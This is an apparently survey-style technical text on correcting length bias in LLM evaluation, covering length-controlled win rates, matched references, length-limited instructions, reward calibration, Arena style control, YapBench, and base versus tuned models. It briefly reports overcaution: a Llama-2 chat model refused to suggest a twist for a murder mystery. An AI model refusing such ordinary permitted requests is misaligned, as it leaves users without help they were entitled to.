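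Some papers give an outdated reason for trusting the length-controlled (LC) win rate. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports it because it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena", citing the 2024 result, but Arena-Hard and IFEval both did better in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The 0.98 correlation also applies to the original judge and baseline, and Tsai and colleagues point out that their own scores use neither. A laboratory that uses a newer judge would have to repeat the comparison with human rankings and the tests with prompts for short and long answers before relying on the 2024 results.

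## Other ways to take length out of a comparison

The length-controlled (LC) win rate still changes when a model writes to a set length. When Hu and colleagues limited GPT-4's answers to five different word ranges, its LC win rate varied from 36.2% to 54.3%. The raw win rate varied almost three times as much, so the regression removes much of the effect of length. Other methods summarise the verdicts differently, change what the judge compares, or correct the scores that a model gives to single answers.

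### Balancing and normalising the verdicts

Dubois and colleagues tested two simpler corrections that other people had proposed for AlpacaEval. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it is shorter. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on 600 instructions where its answer is longer and 20% of the time on 205 where it is shorter. Its raw win rate is 49.8%, but its balanced win rate is 40% because the two groups count equally.

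This method assumes that the two groups are similar apart from length and that both are large enough to give a stable figure. If a model writes less than the baseline on only ten instructions, those ten verdicts make up half the score and can alone give it a standard error of about 8 points. The method also ignores the size of the length difference. If a model's longer answers exceed the baseline's by 1,000 characters and its shorter ones fall short by 50, the model still has an advantage with a judge biased toward length.

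The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Of the functions that Dubois and colleagues tried, a logistic curve worked best:

normalised win rate ∝ raw win rate / logistic(average length difference / T)

The temperature T sets how quickly the divisor grows with length. The normalised score is no longer a true win rate, because the two models' scores may not add up to 100% and a single score can exceed 100%. Suppose the divisor is scaled to equal 1 at equal length. A wordy model with a raw win rate of 60% and a divisor of 1.4 scores 42.9%, and the baseline, with a raw win rate of 40% and a divisor of 0.6, scores 66.7%, for a total of 109.5%. A terse model with a raw win rate of 70% and a divisor of 0.6 would score 117%.

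| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from truncating weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |

The balanced score fails badly on the truncation test described in the previous section. Nearly all the answers longer than the baseline's are good ones that the test left intact, so they win almost every time, while the truncated answers almost always lose. Averaging the two groups' win rates raises the score from 3.7% to about 44.5%, which is higher than the regression's score for GPT-4's intact answers. Normalising inflates the score much less because it only multiplies the raw 3.7%, in this case by roughly two.

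The regression has the best correlation, but only by a small margin over the normalised score. Dubois and colleagues also chose it because its output still behaves like a win rate and because it estimates a defined causal quantity. The balanced method remains a useful check when nobody has tampered with the answers, especially if the win rates for the two groups are reported separately, with the number of instructions in each.

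### References of matching length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each model answer with a reference answer in the same length range. It uses five sets of GPT-4 answers as references, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. If a model writes 450 words on an instruction, the judge compares its answer with the reference of 400–600 words.

Hu and colleagues had people judge the same comparisons. The table shows win rates for GPT-4's answers under three of the prompts from their earlier experiment, first against the usual AlpacaEval baseline and then against references of matching length.

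| Prompt | People, usual baseline | LC win rate, usual baseline | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The LC win rate estimates the verdict at equal length, so people's verdicts on the matched pairs are a fairer standard for it than their verdicts on the usual pairs, where the answers differ in length. Hu and colleagues compare it with verdicts on the usual pairs, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that the LC method has inherent problems. Against verdicts on the matched pairs, the gaps shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

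The LC win rate does worse on concise answers from other models. It gives 25.7% for Llama 3 70B and 31.0% for Qwen1.5 72B, whereas people preferred those answers to matched references only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time. The regression may be extrapolating, since concise answers are probably almost all shorter than the baseline's. The matching may also contribute to the gap, because the references in the lowest range average 146 words, so a 40-word answer would still be compared with a reference more than three times as long.

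The ranges also create a jump in reference length at each boundary. The references average 146 words for a 199-word answer and 355 for a 201-word answer. The shorter set did far worse against GPT-4's normal answers, so a developer could gain by keeping answers just under 200 words. Narrower ranges would reduce the problem but require more references.

Matching depends on the references being equally good at every length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a fixed length may change an answer's quality, and their longest references did worse than their second-longest against GPT-4's normal answers. Two models that write at different lengths are therefore compared with references of different quality, which makes their scores harder to rank.

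With matched references, the judge differed from people by 0.7 to 1.2 points in all nine comparisons that Hu and colleagues ran, three for each of the three models. Chance disagreement would normally make these gaps vary more. A second human study would show whether the agreement is this close.

### A length limit in the instruction

Many requests leave the desired length open. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, therefore proposes stating a limit in the request. Its benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, works as follows:

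1. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large answer each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions without a limit.
2. The shortest of the three answers becomes the baseline, and its word count becomes the limit.
3. The evaluated model receives the instruction with a request to answer in that many words or fewer.
4. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise a GPT-4 judge, which sees the instruction without the limit, compares it with the baseline.

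Many leading models of 2024 often broke the limit. The last column below shows the win rate among answers within the limit, which is the overall win rate divided by the share of answers that met it.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 46.1% | 29.9% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
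| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B has the highest win rate of the five models because it usually kept to the length limit. Among responses within the limit, those from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude won more often than Llama's. Models may keep to the limit more often on easier instructions, so the last column is only a rough guide to quality.

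In the same work, the researchers trained Llama 2 70B with DPO, and then trained another version on preference pairs that also contained length limits. Violations of the limits fell from 65.8% to 7.1%, and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limits, since the win rate among responses within them hardly changed, from about 13.5% to 14.6%.

This score is reasonable for a product in which length matters, such as a voice assistant, but it isolates content quality poorly, particularly for base models. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 1,935 words and broke 71.6% of the limits.

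The baseline answer is exactly as long as the limit, so an answer within the limit can't win by being longer. But a judge biased toward length will still mark down answers that are much shorter, which gives developers a reason to train models to use all the words they are allowed.

### Correcting a reward model's scores

Reward models score answers one at a time, so there may be no baseline with a length to match. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct such scores by comparing each answer with others of similar length. They assume that the score r is the sum of the answer's true quality r* and a bonus b that depends only on its length:

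r(answer) = r*(answer) + b(length)

The method estimates the length bonus by pooling all the scored answers and finding the typical score at each length. The simplest version averages the scores of answers within a set distance of that length. A more robust version, locally weighted regression, fits a line to the nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight, then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Subtracting the typical score for an answer's length from its original score gives the corrected score.

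Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a score of 3.0, and answer B has 900 characters and a score of 2.6. If answers as long as A typically score 2.5 and answers as long as B typically score 1.8, subtracting the typical scores leaves 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the correction ranks B first.

The method works only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. If stronger models write more, the typical score for long answers is high partly because those answers are better, and the correction removes some of the score they got for quality. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the estimated length bonus in such cases. Choosing the fraction requires knowing how much of the preference for length is justified, which can't be determined from the scores alone. The method also needs enough answers near every length and a bonus that changes gradually with length.

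On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better of two answers, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 models by an average of 3.11 points. Calibration can also correct a GPT-4 judge's verdicts. Huang and colleagues compared the AlpacaEval rankings based on these corrected verdicts with two versions of the August 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking, the ordinary one and one adjusted for length.

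| AlpacaEval verdicts by GPT-4 Turbo | Correlation with ordinary Arena ranking | Correlation with length-adjusted Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.944 | 0.917 |
| Length-controlled | 0.953 | 0.969 |
| Local regression | 0.947 | 0.965 |

Both corrections help much more when the human votes are adjusted too, as expected if voters and the judge both favour length. This result supports the LC method more strongly than the 2025 recheck by Liu and colleagues, which found no benefit against a style-controlled ranking. The two comparisons used different models and adjustments, so it remains unclear whether the LC method helps with newer models.

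When reward-model scores are available, local regression is simpler than the LC method, does almost as well, and doesn't require knowing which model wrote each answer. In the experiment, it reduced gameability for all eight reward models to between 9.0% and 11.8%, compared with 9.5% to 18.3% for the LC method.

### Style control for human votes

People's votes can also need adjusting for length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, the adjustment for style that Chatbot Arena introduced in August 2024. The regression includes an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

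For each feature, the regression divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalises the result. This expresses a length difference as a proportion of the answers' combined length. The ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term would be the same for both pairs, because both gaps are 20 tokens.

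| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as the normalisation suggests, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an increase of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists could equally be a preference for length.

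Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Several models can share a place. Opus rose only to 14th when the regression controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. The length coefficient is by far the largest, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' styles.

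Votes on many pairs of models make the coefficients fairly precise, but the analysis is still observational. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more often correct. The regression would attribute some of that benefit to length and give the model too little credit. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from the effect of better reasoning.

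Length and formatting are only part of style. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that links, bold text and emojis also sway preference models, and that language models can exploit this to rank higher on AlpacaEval and the Arena. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later expanded the regression to include the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This analysis is also observational, and cheerful answers may tend to be better in other ways.

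The operators have since renamed the site Arena, and they still maintain a style-controlled version of its text ranking. After andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published dataset lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, a maintainer updated it by hand. The method has also spread to other rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a human-vote ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time makes sense because longer answers usually take longer to appear and users may dislike waiting.

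### Measuring excess length directly

All of these corrections try to stop length from affecting a quality score. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, instead measure unnecessary length itself, without a judge. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough: 60 empty or unclear messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. Each comes with the shortest answer that its makers consider correct, clear and sufficient. The score for a prompt is the number of extra characters:

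YapScore = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

For "Who wrote 1984?", the sufficient answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model that replies "1984 was written by George Orwell." uses 34 characters and scores 21, the difference. The overall YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories, so a few very long answers have little effect.

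GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models in the January 2026 results, had the lowest YapIndex at 22.7, compared with 51.2 for GPT-4 and 86.8 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 added a median of 21 extra characters to one-line code answers but 190 to replies to unclear messages, where a short request for clarification would have been enough. Borisov and colleagues see a mild upward trend in verbosity over time, but the correlation is 0.21 across 57 models, which could well be chance.

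YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues consider the questions trivial for any instruction-tuned model. A wrong one-word answer would get a perfect score, and so would an empty reply. The benchmark also assumes that readers want the minimum, although someone asking for a shell command may welcome a warning about what it deletes. Because every prompt needs only a short answer, the benchmark can't measure padding in longer writing, such as a travel post or a long explanation. Borisov and colleagues plan to add control prompts that deserve long answers.

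### Which method suits which comparison

| Comparison | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing verdicts against one baseline, with both longer and shorter answers | Length-controlled win rate | Removes credit for useful detail |
| Quick check of the same verdicts | Length-balanced win rate, with group sizes | One group may be tiny, and truncation can inflate the score |
| Only the raw win rate and average lengths are available | Length-normalised win rate | The result isn't a true win rate |
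| Nearly all answers are shorter or longer than the baseline's | New judging against matched references, as in AdapAlpaca | Wide ranges, and references of uneven quality |
| Assistants that must keep to a stated length | AlpacaEval-LI | Mixes obedience with quality |
| Reward-model scores for single answers | Local regression | Assumes longer answers are no better on average |
| Human votes across many pairs of models | Style control | Length may stand in for better reasoning |
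| Replies to requests that need only a few words | YapBench | Doesn't check correctness |

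## Base and lightly tuned models compared at equal length

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the length-controlled (LC) win rate to compare base models with tuned ones. They wanted to find out how little a base model needs before it follows instructions.

### A base model against its own tuned version

The experiments used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. OLMo is weaker, but its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining text, and there is no such guarantee for Llama 2.

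In every comparison, the opponent was the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,030 instruction–response pairs. A variant that scores 50% therefore does as well as ordinary instruction tuning on a small dataset. The opponent is far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, so these figures aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.

| What the base model received | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
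| Training on LIMA's responses, without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | – |

These are all LC win rates averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.7 points. At equal length, the LIMA-tuned model is estimated to beat its unprompted base model about 98% of the time for Llama and 95% for OLMo, so the lead from light instruction tuning remains large after the length correction.

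However, the second row of the table shows that a model can get most of that lead with very little of the instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty text and trained the model on the responses alone, and it still came within 7 points of parity.

They checked two possible shortcuts. Some responses restate the question at the start, which could teach the model how answers relate to questions. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 such responses, OLMo still scored 43.3%, although the five runs varied more. The labels that mark the user's and the assistant's text might also have given the model a hint, but Llama scored 41.8% when the labels were replaced with A and B.

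A likelier explanation is that the base model can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to another instruction. Llama-2-7B did this 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo did it 74.5% of the time before and 74.3% after. The base model doesn't tend to write an answer, because other continuations of the text are more probable.

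The 43% results are also the least likely to be distorted by length. Both models learned from nearly the same responses, so their answers are probably similar in length, which would leave the regression little to correct.

### Training on one narrow task

Hewitt and colleagues found that training on a single task affects a model's responses mainly when a request resembles the training data. A model trained on poems, for example, usually doesn't answer a question about US state names with a poem. The mathematics model writes fairly ordinary answers to requests unlike its training data, but it tends to end them with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples do.

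Chess is the exception. Almost all the chess-trained models' answers are chess games, and the Llama version scores no better than the base model. This is a useful check on the judge because each chess-trained model was trained on a thousand texts with proper endings. Learning to finish a text isn't enough to raise the score if the text has nothing to do with the request.

The other four tasks raise Llama's score to between 14.6% and 23.7%. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that scores above about 10% correspond to reasonable responses, while typical base-model output scores in the low single digits. By that standard the models follow instructions, but they lose at least three times out of four to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a thousand examples.

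### Three rules written by hand

The rules involve no training. At each step the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the rules add a score r to some tokens. A score multiplies a token's probability by e^r, after which the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · e^{r(w, x)}

Here w is the next token and x is the text so far. The rules are as follows:

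1. The end-of-sequence token, the symbol a model emits to stop writing, gets a score of 15 × (tokens written so far) / 250.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. Words such as "I" and "should", with which base models often start a refusal, become much less likely, as do the symbols used in the formatting labels. Bullets, heading marks, line breaks and the exclamation mark become more likely.
3. Every token that has already appeared gets a score of −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth before rescaling.

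The first rule has little effect at the start but soon makes the response very likely to end. If the base model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.1% at every step, the first rule alone raises that to 2% after 50 tokens, when the score is 3. The probability is 29% after 100 tokens and 89% after 150.

| Rules in use (Llama-2-7B) | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
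| Without the end-of-sequence rule | 10.4% |
| Without the penalty on repeated tokens | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed token scores | 16.3% |

Removing the end-of-sequence rule causes the largest drop in the length-controlled score, 14 points. A base model that doesn't stop usually goes on to produce something worse than padding, such as repetition or an invented question from the user. A judge that marks this down is reacting to bad content, and a regression with a single term for length can't separate the effect of that content from the effect of length itself. Users also want a model to stop when it has finished answering, so it would be wrong to treat the whole 14 points as bias.

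The fixed token scores also make lists, headings and exclamation marks more likely, and the LC win rate doesn't control for a judge's preference for formatting or a cheerful tone. Removing the fixed scores lowers the win rate by 8.1 points, but part of that drop comes from more refusals, and Hewitt and colleagues didn't test the formatting tokens separately.

A model can score 24.4% and still give many poor answers. Hewitt and colleagues print three answers from the rule-based model and say that only one, about the rules of kickball, is really good. Another, about how US states got their names, opens with the country's size and population. The result shows that such simple rules exist, but the researchers had to choose the rules and their weights by hand, using a separate set of 56 instructions.

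### Base models that write too much

Base models are especially likely to violate positivity, the requirement that some of a model's answers be longer than the opponent's and some shorter. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, a base model can repeat the same lines until it reaches the program's length limit. If it does this on nearly every instruction, nearly all its answers will be much longer than the opponent's.

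As in the earlier example of a model that always wrote too little, the regression can then estimate only a combined value, here the sum of the model term θ and the length coefficient φ. A win rate of 2.4% corresponds to a sum of about −3.7 if instruction difficulty is left out. The verdicts fit each of these cases about equally well:

| Model term θ | Length coefficient φ | What it would mean | LC win rate |
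|---|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | +1 | The extra length helped the base model | 0.9% |
| −3.7 | 0 | Length made no difference | 2.4% |
| −2.7 | −1 | The extra length hurt it | 6.3% |

The penalty on the length coefficient would favour the middle case, in which the LC win rate is close to the raw one. The uncertainty matters little for the main comparison, since even 6.3% is far below 43%. It matters more for small differences, such as that between the Llama (2.4%) and OLMo (4.7%) base models.

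If a base model answered a few easy instructions briefly and well but rambled on all the others, the regression would attribute many of its losses to excess length and overestimate its win rate at equal length. This is the reverse of the truncation test, with long answers in place of truncated ones.

The rule-based model may have the opposite problem. According to a comment in Hewitt and colleagues' code, all of its answers ended before 250 tokens, very roughly 165 words. If the LIMA-tuned opponent usually writes more than that, most of the rule-based answers are shorter than the opponent's. Without the end-of-sequence rule, the same model probably writes too much. The 24.4% and 10.4% scores would then be estimates from opposite ends of the length scale, and the regression could account for some of the gap between them. Hewitt and colleagues don't report answer lengths or raw win rates, either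 of which would help settle this.

In future comparisons, evaluators could easily cut each base answer where the model starts generating a new question, as a chat program would, and report the score with and without the cut. They could also report how many answers are longer and how many are shorter than the opponent's, to help readers judge how far to trust the regression.

### Examples in the prompt

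URIAL, the prompt with rules and three example answers, avoids much of this trouble because the examples show the model where an answer ends. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, measured its LC win rate in the standard AlpacaEval 2.0 setting, against GPT-4 Turbo. The rate varied widely with the base model. It was 8.22% for Mistral-7B-v0.2, 7.28% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.81% for a long-context variant of Llama-2-7B, and 14.77% for the much larger Mixtral-8x22B.

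They also replaced URIAL's examples with random ones from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 instructions and answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92% | 2.99% |
| URIAL's three | 8.22% | 7.28% |
| One from SkillMix | 11.98% | 8.66% |
| Three from SkillMix | 12.50% | 11.56% |
| Ten from SkillMix | 14.86% | 15.11% |
| Fifty from SkillMix | 13.80% | 15.49% |

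One example raises Mistral's LC win rate from about 3% to 12%, and using more than ten brings no clear further gain. A newer base model with ten good examples therefore scores above some tuned models, since Klu's copy of the July 2024 leaderboard lists LC win rates of 9.2% for Vicuna-13B and 10.4% for Gemma-7B-Instruct.

Some of SkillMix's advantage over URIAL may come from style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also AlpacaEval's judge, so a base model that copies their style may score higher for sounding like the judge. Consistent with this, three SkillMix examples did much better than URIAL's on AlpacaEval when the model was Mistral, but about the same on MT-Bench, where the judge is an earlier GPT-4. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's examples and added three carefully selected ones from SkillMix, the LC win rates were only 8.55% and 8.19%. URIAL's examples came last in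 that prompt, so the models may have followed their style most closely.

Experiments with prompts also agree with the finding that a model can learn from responses alone. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of URIAL's examples and scored the first answers on MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with the complete examples, 6.83 with the answers alone and 4.48 with the questions alone. Base models seem to need a demonstration of what an answer looks like. When the researchers paired each question with the answer to a different question, the model scored 5.69, below the 6.25 it scored without examples.

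### The gap to the official assistants

An LC win rate of 8.22% would be more informative beside the score of Mistral's own tuned version, but Zhao and colleagues didn't run the official tuned models on AlpacaEval. They compared those models with URIAL on MT-Bench, which has no length control.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, official tuned version | Both answers, URIAL | Both answers, official tuned version |
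|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

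URIAL scores higher than the official version on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used when they introduced the method. For the other seven models, the official version leads by between 0.5 and 1.45 points. Across all nine models, its average lead is about 2 points on the follow-up question, compared with 0.8 on the first. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL does badly on the follow-up because its examples contain no follow-up questions. When they extended the examples to two turns, the score for Llama-3.1-8B's second answer rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official version's 7.73. AlpacaEval has only single instructions, so its LC win rate would not reflect this weakness.

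We can't tell from these scores how much of the lead is due to length, because the answers' lengths aren't given. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, the breakdown by subject hints that length isn't the main cause. If the official version led mainly by writing more, its lead should be larger on open-ended explanation than on questions with a short correct answer. Instead, it leads by 3.25 points in mathematics and 2.83 in extracting information from a text, but by only 0.8 in the humanities and 0.6 in science.

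This calls for caution because URIAL already scores 9.00 in the humanities, which leaves the official version little room to do better, and each category has only ten questions. Mistral-7B-v0.2 also shows a different pattern, with almost no lead in mathematics (0.05) and a large one in science (1.87). The Llama results are consistent with a real gain in ability, but length and style could explain more of the Mistral results.

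### What decoding settings contribute

Part of the apparent effect of URIAL's prompt comes from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues ran their base models with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and a penalty on repeated tokens. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answers of MT-Bench without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the official tuned version scored about the same under all the settings that Zhao and colleagues tried. Tuning therefore also makes a model less sensitive to decoding settings.

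The penalty on repeated tokens serves the same purpose as the third hand-written rule above, so this base model already had some help. Adding URIAL to the prompt seems to make little difference on MT-Bench, where it raises the score by only 0.39, but it nearly triples the LC win rate on AlpacaEval, from 2.92% to 8.22%. An answer can get a respectable grade on its own and still almost always lose to GPT-4 Turbo's. Neither benchmark is enough by itself to show how far a base model is from being an assistant.

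### Word counts in the original URIAL evaluation

When Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, they noted that leaderboards based on an overall win rate tend to favor longer answers. They therefore had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 on separate qualities, such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and reported the average word count beside the scores. They didn't adjust the scores for length, but some of the word counts are close enough for a rough comparison.

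| System | Average score | Helpfulness | Depth | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.44 | 4.36 | 3.89 | 155 |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL, three examples | 4.63 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL, eight examples | 4.62 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 161 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4.67 | 4.50 | 4.28 | 258 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL, three examples | 4.74 | 4.72 | 4.30 | 171 |

With three examples, the Mistral base model wrote 20% more than the tuned version, so length could explain its lead. With eight examples, it wrote almost the same amount as the tuned version and kept nearly all of the lead, which a bias towards long answers can't easily explain. Such a bias also can't easily explain the result for Llama-2-70B, where the base model with URIAL scored slightly higher than the preference-tuned chat model while writing a third less.

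Human readers leaned the same way in a small test on 100 instructions. They preferred URIAL in 20.0% of comparisons with Mistral-7B-Instruct, preferred the tuned model in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. For Llama-2-70B the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%.

These results depend as much on the tuned opponents as on the base models. The Llama chat model was so cautious that it refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, which lowers helpfulness at any length. On the first answer in MT-Bench, URIAL scored 0.18 higher than Mistral's official v0.1 model but 1.07 lower than the next release, v0.2. The smaller Llama-2-7B fits the general pattern better. With eight examples, it wrote 179 words on average, close to Vicuna-7B's 185, but scored 4.08 for helpfulness against Vicuna's 4.43.

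### The surviving share of a gap

The surviving share is one measure of how much of a tuned model's advantage remains after the length correction. It is the gap between two models' LC win rates divided by the gap between their raw win rates. If the raw gap is 20 points and the LC gap is 15, the surviving share is 75%.

How much of the gap between two models survives length control depends on the scale used to measure it. Dubois and colleagues report raw and LC scores for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Alpaca-7B, in the earlier table of concise, standard and verbose prompts. The two models have different base models, so their scores can illustrate the arithmetic but can't isolate the effect of tuning. With the standard prompt, the raw scores are 18.3% and 2.6%, a gap of 15.7 points. The LC scores are 23.7% and 5.9%, a gap of 17.8 points. Measured in percentage points, 113% of the gap survives,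 as if length had put Mixtral at a disadvantage.

The gap between Mixtral and Alpaca is 2.13 in log-odds before length control and 1.60 after, so 75% of it remains. The correction raised both models' win rates because both usually write less than GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca gained more in log-odds (0.85 against 0.33), but Mixtral gained more in percentage points (5.4 against 3.3), because Alpaca's win rates are so close to zero that a given change in log-odds adds few points.

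Log-odds are the better scale here because the regression adds and removes the effect of length in log-odds. However, they magnify small errors in very low scores. If Alpaca's true LC win rate were half a point higher or lower, the surviving share would be 71% or 80%.

The share also changes with the prompt, even for the same two models:

| Prompt | Raw gap, points | LC gap, points | Surviving share, points | Surviving share, log-odds |
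|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 11.7 | 18.5 | 158% | 90% |
| Standard | 15.7 | 17.8 | 113% | 75% |
| Verbose | 21.7 | 16.4 | 76% | 59% |

From the concise prompt to the verbose one, the LC gap stays fairly steady in points, but the raw gap nearly doubles. Most of the change in the ratio of the LC gap to the raw gap therefore comes from how much the models wrote. Saying that "three quarters of the advantage is real" would be true only for one prompt and one scale, so it is safer to report the two gaps than their ratio.

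In other cases the scale makes little difference. In Klu's copy of the leaderboard, Vicuna-13B has a raw win rate of 5.8% and Davinci001, an early OpenAI model, has 2.8%. Their LC win rates are 9.2% and 9.0%, so length control removes almost the whole gap on either scale. However, if nearly all of Davinci001's answers were much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, its LC score would rest on extrapolation.

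The effect of the three hand-written rules also looks larger in log-odds than in percentage points. Llama-2-7B starts at a win rate of 2.4%, and 50% would match the LIMA-tuned model. The rules close 46% of that gap in percentage points and 69% in log-odds.

Calculating the surviving share for instruction tuning requires the raw and LC win rates of both a base or lightly tuned model and a tuned version of the same base model, all against one baseline. Hewitt and colleagues report only LC win rates. Zhao and colleagues report LC win rates for the prompted base models, but not their raw win rates or any AlpacaEval scores for the official versions. Lin and colleagues didn't use win rates against a common baseline. Publishing the missing raw win rates would take almost no work, since the verdicts already exist.

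New comparisons would also need a careful choice of base model. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. A base model already trained on thousands of instructions and answers will need less tuning to act like an assistant, so the measured advantage of tuning will shrink for a reason unrelated to length.

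## How much of the gain from further training is length

The step from an instruction-tuned model to a preference-tuned one is better documented, because several groups have published raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates for the same model before and after training. In the best-known study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which predates the LC win rate, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues argue that RLHF improved their models largely by making the answers longer.

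### Reward within length bands

Singhal and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-7B, trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, and used PPO to raise the reward. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum StackExchange and treats the one with more upvotes as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in a conversation and was instructed to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

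PPO raised the reward on all three, but it also lengthened the answers. To separate the two changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. They calculated the gain in average reward within each band, then averaged these gains, weighting each band by its number of answers.

Suppose short answers earn an average reward of 0 before training and 0.1 after, and long answers earn 1.0 before and 1.1 after. The gain within each length group is 0.1. If training also raises the proportion of long answers from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, is independent of length.

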